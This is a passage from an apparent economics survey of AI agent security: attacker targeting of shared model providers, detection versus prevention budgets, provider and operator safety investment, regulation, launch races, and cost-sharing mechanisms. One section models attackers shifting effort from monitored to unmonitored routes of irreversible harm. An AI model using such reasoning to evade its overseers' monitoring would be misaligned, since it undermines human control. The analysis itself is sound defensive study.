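Attackers can also move towards systems that many operators depend on. Nagaraj and Lee compare an attack on a shared system with an attack on a single operator. The gain from attacking the shared system grows with the number of operators that rely on it, while the cost stays the same, so the shared system becomes the better target once enough operators rely on it.

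Suppose breaking into a model provider earns an attacker $10,000 for each operator that uses the model, while robbing one operator directly earns $100,000. Attacking the provider costs $900,000 more than attacking an operator, because the provider has better defences and its attackers face a greater risk of punishment. The attacker prefers the provider once it serves more than 100 operators. If the provider adds security that raises the extra cost to $1.4 million, the threshold rises to 150.

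The threshold also depends on what the attacker wants. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, an attacker motivated by profit switches to the shared system once 36 operators use it, and one who mainly wants to cause damage does so at 5. When the attacker can also choose its effort, the probability of an attack on the shared system rises with the number of operators, from 5% with 100 to 10% with 200 in their example. Each operator that adopts a popular model therefore slightly increases the danger for all the others, and this externality exists even if a breach can't spread between operators.

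Nagaraj and Lee assume that the cost of an attack stays constant as the number of users grows. But a provider with more customers can usually afford more security, so the cost of an attack might rise with the number of users. In that case, a popular system is more attractive to attackers only if the payoff from an attack grows faster than its cost.

### Detection that moves the attack

Nagaraj and Lee also consider an attacker with two routes, one that the operator can monitor and one that it can't. With the purchasing agent, the monitored route might be payments to unfamiliar accounts, and the unmonitored route might be the slow corruption of supplier records. The attacker divides one unit of effort between them. Spending S on detection multiplies the attacker's return on the monitored route by e^(−S) and leaves the return on the other unchanged.

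In their example, the attacker puts a share x into the monitored route and maximises

e^(−S)√x + 0.4√(1 − x).

As S rises, the attacker shifts its effort to the unmonitored route and does more harm through it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection pushes attackers towards harm that operators can neither see nor reverse.

The conclusion depends on the attacker having a fixed unit of effort. Suppose the attacker instead pays a constant price for effort, set so that it chooses the same total when the operator spends nothing on detection. It then adds effort to each route until the marginal return equals the price. Detection doesn't change the return on the unmonitored route, so effort there stays the same, and the attacker doesn't redirect the effort it withdraws from the monitored route.

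| Detection spending S | Unmonitored harm, fixed effort | Total harm, fixed effort | Unmonitored harm, paid effort | Total harm, paid effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Total harm falls in both cases, even though unmonitored harm rises when effort is fixed. Detection therefore does more harm than good only if harm through the unmonitored route is much worse than harm through the monitored one. If each unit of unmonitored harm were ten times as bad, four units of detection spending would raise the total from about 2.4 to 4.0 with fixed effort, but would lower it from 2.4 to 1.5 with paid effort.

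Nagaraj and Lee go on to divide a fixed security budget B between detection, S, and prevention, B − S. Prevention here means taking a dangerous ability away from the agent, such as the ability to make unlimited payments. They write the total risk as

be^(−S) + λ(1 + δS)e^(−2(B − S)).

The first term is ordinary, reversible harm, which starts at level b. The second is irreversible harm, where λ is the attacker's capability and δ measures how strongly detection pushes attacks towards such harm. Once λ reaches be^(2B)/(2 + δ), it is best to spend nothing on detection. With b, B and δ all equal to 1, this threshold is about 2.46.

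This result mostly applies to operators with small budgets who face dangerous attackers, since doubling the budget raises the threshold from 2.46 to about 18. It is therefore not general advice to stop monitoring. Even without displacement (δ = 0), there is still a threshold, at 3.69, because prevention reduces the irreversible harm and detection does not.

The formula also combines two incompatible assumptions about the attacker's effort. The 2 in the last exponent comes from another of their results, in which the attacker cuts its effort because prevention makes attack less rewarding. The δ comes from the result in which total effort is fixed. If effort is fixed throughout, the 2 drops out of the exponent and the threshold falls to 1.36. If the attacker can adjust its total effort throughout, δ is zero and the threshold is 3.69. An operator facing an attacker with a capability of 2 should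 therefore abandon detection if effort is fixed, but keep some if it can vary.

### Does attack effort shrink or move?

The models differ most on what happens to attackers' effort when a defence makes it unprofitable. In Majumdar and Chavan's game the effort disappears, in Nagaraj and Lee's detection result all of it moves to another route, and in Bono's conjecture it moves to another operator. One operator's protection may help others if it discourages attackers in general, but it can harm them if the effort moves, and subsidising it could then make matters worse.

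Both cases probably occur. A criminal group with a fixed staff will look for other work for its members, and a state agency with orders to reach a particular target won't give up because one route has become harder. An attacker who rents computing power, however, can rent less. Bono argues that AI is making attacks depend less on skill and more on computing power, which would make effort easier to scale down as well as up. But cheap automation can also make it easier to switch targets.

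Neither the three papers nor the surveys of operators measure attack effort. The surveys count incidents, which can fall because attackers succeed less often, try less or go elsewhere. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need records of attempts, including failed ones, from many operators before and after some of them adopt a new defence. A provider could collect this data by switching on a new filter for randomly chosen customers.

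Suppose each of twenty operators faces 1,000 attempts a month, and ten of them get the filter. Attempts on those ten fall to 400 each, while attempts on the other ten rise to 1,450 each. Of the 600 attempts that each protected operator avoided, 450 moved to unprotected operators and 150 disappeared, so displacement is 75%. A researcher who only compared the two groups afterwards would find a difference of 1,050 and greatly overestimate the filter's effect. The unprotected operators can't serve as a control group because the filter also changes how often they are attacked. The study would need separate groups of operators that don't share attackers, with the filter switched on in only some groups.

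Counting attempts would still miss some of an attacker's effort. An attacker may send fewer messages but spend longer on each, and attempts through unmonitored routes leave no record. Decoy agents that handle no real money could reveal some of these attempts, as could detailed investigations after breaches. Rare attackers are even harder to study. Nagaraj and Lee point out that most recorded incidents come from criminals who avoid the best-defended shared systems, so even a long and complete record might reveal little about an attacker who aims to disrupt those systems.

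## Model providers and competing operators

A provider that trains its model to ignore planted instructions protects every operator that uses the model, while an operator that adds its own training protects only itself. It may therefore be cheapest for the provider to do much of this training, but its reward depends on what operators will pay for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a theoretical preprint with no data, studies this problem with one provider and several operators that compete for the same customers.

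### Tsoy's four-stage game

The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give its model. Each operator then bargains with the provider over an access fee. Next, the operators decide how much further training to pay for. Finally, they choose how much to sell, and the total amount sold determines their prices. Everyone knows what happened in earlier stages and anticipates the later ones.

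Only operators are fined or lose reputation when an accident happens. The provider still has a reason to invest, because operators will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents.

Let n be the amount of safety data the provider uses and k the amount an operator adds. The operator's total protection is

x = k + n^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fit the operator's tasks less well than its own. An untrained model starts at n = 1. Accidents add b/x^β to the cost of each sale, where b is the cost at x = 1 and β measures how quickly training reduces it. Tsoy points out that Gordon and Loeb used the same formula for security breaches.

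Under Gordon and Loeb's rule for where to stop spending, each operator has a fixed target for x, so if the provider supplies more of it, the operator buys correspondingly less.

Tsoy gives no numerical example, so this one uses the paper's formulas with invented values. Ten operators sell moderately similar services (γ = 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). A unit of data costs anyone $10,000, β is 1 and ρ is ½. Accidents reduce an operator's profit by $1,000,000/x if its rivals' costs stay the same. The operator's target is then x = 10, where one more unit would save about $10,000, roughly what it costs.

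### Spending to win customers

The ten operators would maximise their combined profit if they agreed on a protection level of 5 instead of 10. Fewer accidents make an operator's service cheaper to run, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. In the example, 75% of what an operator gains this way comes from its rivals' profits, and those gains cancel out when all ten invest.

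This is overinvestment only from the industry's point of view. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and counting that benefit raises the best level to 9.7. That figure excludes the direct harm accidents do to customers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. If customers suffer uncompensated harm equal to the operators' own accident costs, the best level is 13.2. The operators underinvest once that harm exceeds about 8% of those costs.

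These two figures assume that enough training could remove all the harm. The best level of training is lower if every sale carries some harm that training can't remove. Safer agents are cheaper to run, so operators sell more of their services and cause more of that harm.

Adding competitors can make each agent less safe. With twenty operators in a market of the same size, each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs, so the target falls from 10 to 7.7. The level that maximises industry profit falls further, to 2.8, so competing operators still spend more than they would if they colluded.

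### How the provider gets paid

The provider's bargaining power, φ, is the share it can capture of an operator's gain from using the model. If φ is ½ and better training saves an operator $10,000, the provider can raise its fee by $5,000. Because the provider pays the full cost of the training but captures only part of the gain, it invests too little in it.

The type of fee also affects how much the provider invests. In Tsoy's model, an operator with a subscription pays the provider's running costs plus a fixed amount. A per-use fee raises the cost of every sale, so the operator loses customers to its rivals. In the example, each dollar of profit the provider earns from per-use fees costs the operator about $1.23, which limits how much the provider can charge and how much it invests.

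| Arrangement | Provider spends | Each operator spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider adds no training | $0 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| Per-use fee, φ = 0.5 | $31,000 | $80,000 | $828,000 |
| Subscription, φ = 0.5 | $52,500 | $75,000 | $802,500 |
| Subscription, φ = 0.9 | $192,500 | $55,000 | $742,500 |
| Cheapest division of the work | $240,000 | $50,000 | $740,000 |

Total protection is 10 in every row because the operators make up whatever the provider leaves out. The provider's underinvestment here wastes money without making agents less safe. Under a subscription with equal bargaining power, the cheapest division of protection between provider and operators would cost the provider another $187,500 and save the operators $250,000. As a group, the operators would be willing to pay for the extra training, but each bargains separately, after the provider has chosen its investment.

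Protection does fall below the best level when the provider has so many customers that it supplies all the protection itself. Suppose it serves a hundred operators by subscription, each with as much at stake as before, and φ is still ½. The provider then supplies protection of 13.6 and the operators add nothing. The best level, counting profits and customers' benefit from lower prices, is 15.7.

Tsoy suggests that having several providers would lower fees but leave investment unchanged, as long as operators find it costly to switch. This overlooks the number of customers each provider has. If two providers split the ten operators equally, each can recover its training costs from only five. Under a subscription with φ = ½, they would spend about $11,000 between them, some of it on duplicated work, compared with $52,500 for the single provider.

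### Accidents and attacks

Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model covers such everyday errors and excludes catastrophic ones. It assumes that accidents become less frequent as safety data grows, in line with the scaling laws researchers have found for AI training. An attacker, however, would look for whatever weakness the training left.

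The argument about fees should still apply to security, because a provider that makes its model harder to hijack benefits all its customers but can recover only part of that benefit, just as it would if it prevented accidents.

The claim that operators make up any shortfall is less certain. In Tsoy's formula, an operator can always replace the provider's training with its own. But an operator may be unable to retrain the model, and a cap on payments doesn't help an agent recognise a planted instruction. An attacker can also concentrate on whichever protection is weaker. A provider's underinvestment might then increase breaches as well as costs.

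Predicting the number of breaches requires a model of the attacker. In Tsoy's game, one operator's training has no effect on another's accidents, but if attackers choose their targets, that training could push theft towards a rival. The provider's training might deter attacks on all its customers, although a popular model also attracts more attacks. Tsoy's figures for the best division of work leave out all these effects.

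### A minimum standard that lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, requiring operators to reach a minimum level of safety never makes the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that such a requirement can make it less safe. The paper's simplest model has one provider and one operator, which it calls the generalist and the specialist. The provider brings the product to some level of safety, and the operator can raise it further. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and revenue equals the final level of safety.

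Suppose the two split revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.50. If a regulator requires the operator to reach 0.49, the provider can stop investing, because the operator has to make up the difference to stay in business. The operator's costs rise to 0.240, just below its revenue of 0.245, so it complies. Safety falls to 0.49, and the provider's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245.

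| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Operator adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the operator | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the operator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the operator | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 1 for the operator, 0.5 for the provider | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

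The 0.49 standard is Laufer and colleagues' example, although they let the firms negotiate the revenue split after the regulator announces the standard. The provider then gets 88% of the revenue and does half the work, but safety still falls to 0.49. With an equal split, a standard of 0.38 does much more damage, and one below 0.375 has no effect. They prove that, with these costs, for any fixed split that gives both firms some revenue, some standard just below the unregulated safety level reduces safety.

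They recommend regulating both firms. In the last row, each firm earns more than it would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to meet its standard. A standard of 1 for the operator alone also brings safety to 1, but adding a standard for the provider lowers the combined cost and leaves the operator with a profit, which it may need to stay in the market.

### Why the two models disagree

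In the ten-operator example, a standard of 9.8 would change nothing, since the operators already reach 10 without regulation. Yet 9.8 is 98% of the unregulated level, the same proportion as 0.49 to 0.50. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and to the fact that they don't model competition and bargaining directly.

The effect of a minimum standard depends partly on how the operator responds to the provider. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the operator adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, so a provider that cuts its investment lowers the final level of safety and loses revenue. A minimum standard prevents that loss by forcing the operator to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, operators make up the shortfall anyway, so a standard below their target gives the provider no new incentive to invest less.

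The timing of the bargaining matters more. In Laufer and colleagues' analysis, the firms fix their revenue shares before they invest, so a provider keeps the same share even if it leaves more work to the operator. In Tsoy's game, the firms negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more work to operators has a less valuable model to sell and gets a lower fee.

Changing only the bargaining removes the backfiring effect from Laufer and colleagues' example. Suppose the two firms negotiate a fixed fee after the provider has invested, and each gets half of what the operator gains from using the model. Without regulation, the provider adds 0.25 and the operator 0.50, so safety is 0.75. If a regulator requires the operator to reach a safety level of 0.74 and the provider stops investing, the provider's profit falls from 0.188 to 0.096, because it bears half the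 operator's extra costs through a lower fee. The provider therefore keeps investing, and safety stays at 0.75. The same holds for every standard below 0.75, even though costs are still quadratic and the operator still has no competitors.

A regulator considering a standard for operators should therefore look at the operators' contracts with providers. A weak standard is more likely to backfire if the provider has a guaranteed share of revenue than if it has to sell access to a finished model.

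### Who can refuse an agent

Operators also depend on the platforms where their agents work. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders parts through the firm's account on an online marketplace. In *Delegation Rights*, a theoretical preprint, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an agent may use such an account. In their model, a user (here the manufacturer), an agent maker and a platform all invest before they bargain over the value they create together.

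If the platform can refuse the agent, the user and the agent maker have no alternative once they have adapted the agent to that platform. The platform can then demand a larger share of the gains. Because the user and the agent maker expect this, they invest less in the first place. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

The user, the agent maker and the platform divide the value according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which they could join. Suppose the user and the agent maker could earn F without the platform's cooperation. Giving the user the right to proceed without it raises each of their payoffs by F/6 and lowers the platform's by F/3. With that right, an improvement to the agent that increases F by $6,000 earns the agent maker an extra $1,000.

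This right leaves part of the risk unaddressed. The agent maker receives only a third of the benefit of making the agent less harmful to the platform and others. Zhang and Xu therefore propose requiring the platform to admit agents that meet a certified limit on expected harm, while still letting it refuse the rest.

| Who controls access | Agent maker's investment | Expected harm | Total welfare |
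|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 0.050 | 8.78 |
| User | 1.08 | 0.047 | 8.99 |
| User for certified agents, platform for others | 1.96 | 0.030 | 9.86 |

The numbers are illustrative. Welfare is the value of the agent's work minus harm and investment costs. The harm figures are calculated from the paper's formula because the paper reports lower figures than the formula gives. The welfare figure for certification is before subtracting the cost of certifying agents.

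Certification seems to nearly double investment, but this isn't evidence that it would double spending on security, because the model uses a single variable for an agent's safeguards and its ability to do its job. Lower harm accounts for only 0.02 of the 1.08 gain in welfare between the first and last rows, and almost all the rest comes from agents doing more useful work.

The agent maker also wouldn't choose to meet this standard without help. By the paper's formulas, it would earn about 1.2 if it certified its agent and 1.4 if it didn't, before subtracting the cost of the certificate. Zhang and Xu acknowledge the problem and suggest subsidies or lower access fees. A more lenient standard might need less support, but it would require less investment.

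The model is more useful for explaining when a threat of refusal helps. In the two-operator game, the threat to refuse a connection works because the partner can avoid refusal by buying protection. If a platform can refuse an agent no matter how safe it is, the agent's maker cannot rely on security spending to avoid refusal. The threat may then discourage all of the maker's spending, including on security.

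### Competition for speed

In Tsoy's model, all operators start selling at the same time, so investing in safety never makes them late to market. Suppose two companies are about to launch competing purchasing agents. Three months of security testing would cut each company's expected loss from $250,000 to $50,000. The market is worth $1,000,000 in profit, which they split equally if they launch together. If one launches first, it gets 80% of the profit, because customers are reluctant to switch and can't tell which agent is more secure.

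If both companies test, each earns $450,000. If only one tests, it earns $150,000 and its rival, which launches first, earns $550,000. If neither tests, each earns $250,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both skip the tests and each earns $200,000 less than if both had tested. If launching first won only 60% of the market, both would test. The outcome changes at 70%, where the extra profit from launching first equals the $200,000 that testing saves.

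Arora, Caulkins and Telang argued in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) that being able to fix software after launch makes an early release more attractive. Developing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it, so a vendor with a larger market has more reason to release early with more bugs.

Suppose delaying an agent's launch for testing costs the vendor $1,000 per customer in lost profit. Launching now costs $100,000 for a later patch, plus $500 per customer in compensation for breaches before the patch is ready. With more than 200 customers, the vendor launches now. If each customer also suffers $700 in uncompensated losses, an early launch does more harm than good unless customers gain at least $200 each from having the agent sooner. Launching early and patching later is better suited to an agent that drafts orders than to one that pays for them, because a patch can't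 recover stolen money.

*Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman models an extreme case of competition for speed, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of a disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. More information can also increase it. If the teams know one another's skill, the second-best team may drop its precautions to catch up, and the leader can then keep only as many precautions as its lead allows.

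That race has only one winner and could end in catastrophe, so it describes the development of frontier models better than the sale of purchasing agents, where several firms can make a profit. But the two-company example shows that competition can discourage testing even in an ordinary market. Tsoy gets the opposite result because protection in that model lowers an operator's costs and helps it win customers, while testing before a launch loses customers. In both cases, firms ignore the business they take from their rivals. Competition should therefore encourage protection that operators can add without delay, such as better filters on an agent already in use, and discourage protection that postpones a launch.

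## Taxes and subsidies, and the limit on what they can achieve

Operators that free ride on a common filter and companies that skip testing to launch first both ignore other people's losses. The standard remedy is a corrective (Pigouvian) tax, which charges each party for the harm it does to others. In the first payoff table, a $20,000 tax on each unprotected agent would lead both firms to buy protection, as would requiring them to compensate each other.

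This tax collects nothing once both firms protect. A $20,000 subsidy for each protected agent would change the firms' choices in the same way, but someone would have to provide $40,000 a year. Tsoy notes the same drawback in the game between a provider and its operators, where subsidies raise both investment and profits but require extra money from the regulator.

### Setting the rate

When protection comes in degrees, the right rate is the amount that one more dollar of protection saves everyone else. Suppose three operators rely on a common filter, a total-effort game, and each has an expected yearly loss of

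$400,000 × e^(−X),

where X is the group's total spending in units of $100,000. Left alone, they stop at X = ln 4, or $138,600, where another dollar saves the operator that spends it exactly one dollar. The social optimum is X = ln 12, or $248,500. At that point another dollar saves each operator 33 cents, so 67 cents of the benefit goes to the other two. A subsidy of 67 cents per dollar therefore leads the operators to the optimum, at a cost of about $165,700.

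Two recent proposals would apply such taxes to the agents' own dealings. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests a fee for adding material to a database that many agents search, because poor material makes the database worse for all of them. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a tax on each transaction, shared by the two sides. The paper calls this tax Pigouvian, but it depends on the amount transferred, so a $10,000 payment to a trusted supplier would be taxed more than a $50 payment to a thief. The framework can also make each agent bear a chosen share of the expected harm from an interaction, which is closer to Pigou's idea but requires someone to estimate the harm.

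In a large network, tracing the harm each operator causes may be impossible. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) proposes a penalty that doesn't require this tracing. In its model, operators face direct attacks and attacks that spread from infected partners. The number of attacks arriving from each partner is proportional to the partners' average vulnerability raised to some power b. If b is 2, doubling that vulnerability quadruples the attacks. The operators reach the social optimum if each pays a penalty of b times its own losses from attacks that partners passed on. With b = 2, an operator that loses $50,000 a year to such attacks would pay a further $100,000 a year in penalties.

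Charging the victim works in the model because every link runs both ways, so an operator with many partners and weak defences catches and spreads infections in the same proportion. But the contractor in the earlier example can infect five operators and can't catch anything from them, so it would pay no penalty, although it is the one that invests too little. A regulator would also need to estimate b and know which losses came through partners. La offers the model as a guide to how such networks behave and does not expect its numbers to hold in practice.

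### What a mechanism has to achieve

A mechanism can do more than set a tax rate. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the economist Eric Maskin. A parent wants to divide a cake fairly between two children but doesn't know how they will judge the pieces. If one child cuts and the other chooses, each can get a piece they consider at least half, without the parent needing to know how they value the pieces.

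A mechanism for security investment should produce the socially optimal investment. Participation should be voluntary, meaning that no operator would do better by staying out. The budget should also balance, so that the payments the mechanism collects cover those it makes. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, a later paper by Naghizadeh and Liu, compares two established designs that each achieve optimal investment and either voluntary participation or a balanced budget.

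Testing whether operators would participate voluntarily requires predicting what happens when one of them leaves. The remaining members choose what is best for themselves, the operator that left responds, and the result is called the exit equilibrium. *Opting Out of Incentive Mechanisms* (2016), a journal version of the analysis, uses the same concept.

In the three-operator example, the social optimum costs the group $348,500 in spending and expected losses, or $116,200 each if they share the spending equally. If one operator leaves, the other two cut their joint spending to $207,900 (X = ln 8), and each of the three operators then has an expected loss of $50,000. The operator that left spends nothing on protection, because its first dollar would reduce its expected loss by only 50 cents, so its total cost is $50,000. These figures apply the paper's definitions to invented numbers and do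 not appear in the paper.

All three operators would still prefer the scheme to having none. Without the scheme, each would bear $146,200 if they shared the lower spending equally. But each would rather stay out while the other two run the scheme.

### The Pivotal mechanism

The Pivotal mechanism pays operators enough to keep them participating. The designer collects information on every operator's costs and risks and works out the best investment for the group. For each operator, the designer compares the costs the others bear at this optimum with those they would bear in the exit equilibrium without that operator. The operator receives whatever its presence saves the others, or pays whatever its presence costs them.

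In the example, the other two operators bear costs of $232,300 when the third takes part and $307,900 when it leaves, so the third receives the difference of $75,600. Its net cost is then the whole group's cost minus $307,900. Its investment in the scheme doesn't affect the $307,900, so the investment that minimises the group's cost also minimises its own net cost. It also ends up better off than it would be outside the scheme. The same holds for the other two operators, and the designer has to fund payments totalling $226,900.

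### The Externality mechanism

Under the Externality mechanism, operators pay one another for the protection their investments provide. Each operator pays a personal price, called a Lindahl price, for every unit of protection that others provide. This price equals the value of one more unit to that operator.

At the optimum of the example, every operator pays 33 cents for each dollar the others spend. If one operator does all the spending, it spends $248,500 and gets back $165,700. If they spend equally, the payments cancel out. Either way, each operator bears $116,200, and no outside money is needed. But an operator would bear only $50,000 if it left.

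| | Net payment to each operator | Each operator's net cost | Its cost if it leaves | Outside subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | $75,600 | $40,500 | $50,000 | $226,900 |
| Externality, equal spending | $0 | $116,200 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Smallest payment that keeps everyone in | $66,200 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $198,500 |

Rounding each figure to the nearest $100 causes small differences in the table.

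### Why no mechanism always meets all three aims

The last row holds under any set of rules. Each of the three operators could leave and bear a cost of $50,000, so a mechanism that keeps all three can make them bear at most $150,000 in total. The optimum costs $348,500, so the remaining $198,500 has to come from outside. Moving payments from one operator to another doesn't change their combined cost.

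*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* proves that no mechanism based on payments can guarantee all three aims in every security game. An operator that stays out still benefits from the others' protection, which limits what each operator will pay to join. If these maximum payments add up to less than zero, the mechanism needs a subsidy.

The paper's first proof uses a star-shaped network, such as a platform with four suppliers. With the same loss formula, only the platform should invest, because its protection covers everyone. If one supplier left, the platform would cut its spending slightly, raising that supplier's expected loss from $20,000 to $25,000, so each supplier would pay at most $5,000 to stay. The platform would need $80,900 in payments to spend the optimal amount instead of protecting only itself, but the four suppliers would pay at most $20,000 in total.

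The other proof uses an approximation of the weakest-link game, in which a number ρ sets how closely security follows the least protected operator. At ρ = 5, the Externality mechanism meets all three aims with up to nine operators, but no mechanism can do so with ten. At ρ = 20, the limit rises to about 925 operators. In a true weakest-link game, an operator that leaves can't free ride, so the theorem is a greater obstacle to sharing the cost of a common filter than to securing a tool that anyone can poison.

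Naghizadeh and Liu had already argued in 2013 that an operator might gain by staying out, though they left open whether a different mechanism could prevent this. The condition they give for their numerical example requires the operator that stays out to buy a negative amount of protection, which their model rules out. The three-operator example supports the same conclusion without that mistake.

The required subsidy can also be larger than the saving. Compared with having no scheme, the scheme lowers the three operators' combined cost by $90,100 but needs a subsidy of $198,500 to keep them in. The subsidy is a transfer, not a loss, but a government would need a reason beyond the saving to pay it, such as protecting the operators' customers. With ten operators, the subsidy rises to $357,800 and the saving to $669,700. Naghizadeh and Liu likewise find, in their own simulations of identical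 operators, that mechanisms need more outside help where they would do more good.

### Ways round the theorem

A government can make participation in the scheme compulsory. In the example, this would leave all three operators better off than they would be with no scheme, and the budget would balance. It is harder to compel operators in another country.

Operators could also agree that the scheme starts only if everybody joins. An operator that refuses would then bear the same $146,200 cost as without a scheme, so it would prefer to join. The threat to drop the scheme is credible if the other two operators expect all three to go back to equal spending, because going ahead as a pair would cost them $154,000 each. But if they expect the third operator to spend nothing whether or not they go ahead, they do better by going ahead without it, so the threat is not credible. In a large group, the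 rule also lets any one operator block the scheme.

The three aims may be compatible when operators depend mostly on one another. Suppose three operators screen the messages their agents send, and a dollar of screening protects each partner twice as much as it protects the operator that pays. Without any screening, each operator would lose $1,000,000, and $100,000 spent by a partner cuts that loss by 63%. At the optimum, each operator's total cost is $168,800. If one leaves and the others stop screening, the leaver has to protect itself at a total cost of $521,900. If the others continue screening, the leaver's total cost is only $27,000.

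Both outcomes are exit equilibria, so whether anyone leaves depends on which outcome the operators expect. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that members who deal with one another repeatedly could punish a leaver by choosing the outcome worse for it. They also find that in some cases operators that rely heavily on others will pay those best placed to invest, and the Pivotal mechanism runs a surplus.

### Withholding protection or access

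The theorem assumes that nobody can withhold protection from an outsider. This is true of the benefit an operator gets when its partners suffer fewer breaches, but less so of a filter, which is software that members can keep to themselves. In the three-operator example, an operator without any access to the common filter would have to spend $138,600 on its own protection and would bear $238,600 in total, so it would rather pay its $116,200 share. If an operator that leaves would still receive part of the members' protection, and its own spending would protect only itself, it stays as long as that part is below about 59%.

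However, withholding the filter leaves outsiders more exposed, and their breaches may spread to members. An alternative is to withhold access to a marketplace. Suppose the three operators' agents all trade on one online marketplace, which admits only operators that pay their share of the common protection. An operator that leaves the scheme still bears just $50,000 in security costs, but it also loses access to the marketplace. If access is worth at least $66,200 a year to each operator, equal cost sharing keeps all three in the scheme, the budget balances, and investment is optimal.

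The necessary value falls as the group grows, because each member's share of the cost falls. It is $35,800 per operator with ten operators and about $6,000 with a hundred. A large marketplace, or a widely used protocol for messages between agents, could therefore support such a scheme even if each operator valued access only moderately. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that a government could similarly require participation from anyone who wants to do business with it.

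To enforce exclusion, the marketplace must be able to tell which operators have contributed and stop the rest from trading through a member's account. It must also be willing to turn away customers who pay fees. If operators can easily move to a rival marketplace that doesn't require contributions, access to this one may be worth too little to keep them in the scheme.

The more an operator values access, the more the marketplace can charge for it. If access is worth $150,000, an operator will pay its share of the security costs and up to $83,800 more before it prefers to leave. A marketplace could charge high fees without a security scheme, but the scheme gives it an accepted reason to refuse an operator, which it could use to exclude an agent that competes with its own business.

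Zhang and Xu use two disputes to show how hard it is to separate these motives. In the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a shopping agent can save users time by comparing sellers, but it may weaken the signals that a marketplace uses to detect fraud. It may also bypass advertisements, which threatens the marketplace's revenue rather than anyone's safety. In the dispute between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, the platform has a stronger case for restrictions, because an agent that reads a user's messages also reads what other people wrote.

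Under the certification proposal, a platform could refuse an agent that ignored limits on its activity or kept working after the user withdrew permission, but it could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated. An equivalent cost-sharing scheme would publish the required contribution and give every operator that pays it a right of entry. The threat of exclusion would then encourage operators to pay without letting the platform choose its competitors.

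### What the designer has to know

The examples so far assume the designer knows every operator's losses. If the designer has to ask operators for this information, they may have reason to lie. Suppose the three operators share the cost of the filter in proportion to the losses they report. If one reports half its true loss, the designer buys less protection, and that operator's share of the bill falls from a third to a fifth. Its total cost falls from $116,200 to $86,100, while each of the others pays more for weaker protection.

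The standard Pivotal mechanism removes the temptation to misreport, provided that an operator's report can't change the designer's benchmark, which is the cost the others would bear if that operator left the mechanism. In security, this condition can fail because the others' cost depends on whether the operator would protect itself after leaving, and the designer may have to infer that from the operator's report. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* avoids the problem by assuming that everyone's costs are known.

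Suppose one of the three operators would lose $1,000,000 without protection instead of $400,000. If it left the scheme, it would pay for enough protection to keep the others' combined losses at $80,000. If it reports its potential loss honestly, its net cost is $309,000. If it claims it would lose only $700,000, the designer concludes that it would spend nothing outside the scheme and that the other two would bear $307,900. The designer therefore pays it far more to stay, and its net cost drops to $82,900. To prevent this, a designer would need evidence beyond the operator's word of what it would do outside the scheme.

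In 2013, Naghizadeh and Liu adapted a message-exchange scheme from the work of Leonid Hurwicz. It achieves the same result as the Externality mechanism without asking operators for their losses. Each operator proposes how much every operator should invest and submits a list of prices. The designer averages the investment proposals. The operators form a notional ring, and each one's prices are the difference between the price lists of the next two operators, so it can't set its own prices. An operator also pays a penalty if its investment proposal differs from its neighbour's, and further transfers return the penalties to the group.

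In equilibrium, the investment proposals match and the penalties are zero. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium has the optimal investment. The designer therefore doesn't need to know anyone's losses, although it must still check that operators make the investments they agreed to.

They leave open how the operators would find an equilibrium. Each operator has to propose investments and prices for the whole group, which makes 200 numbers in total for ten operators and 80,000 for two hundred. Each may have to revise its proposals many times as others change theirs. Laboratory subjects rarely settled on an equilibrium even in the much simpler weakest-link games.

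Operators can also manipulate the price lists. Once the investment proposals match, an operator's list affects what two others pay but not its own bill. It therefore loses nothing immediately by submitting the wrong prices, and one of those two could pay it to do so. The overcharged operator would then propose different investments, and the group would no longer be in equilibrium. The proof covers only operators that act alone, so it doesn't rule out such side deals.

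## Liability, minimum standards and insurance

The mechanisms in the previous section need information about losses before they occur, whereas a court can measure the damage afterwards. Liability therefore works much like a tax on harm, except that an operator pays only if its agent does damage and a victim sues successfully.

### What a court has to know

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two main liability rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, while under negligence they pay only if they took less than due care, the level of care the court considers adequate.

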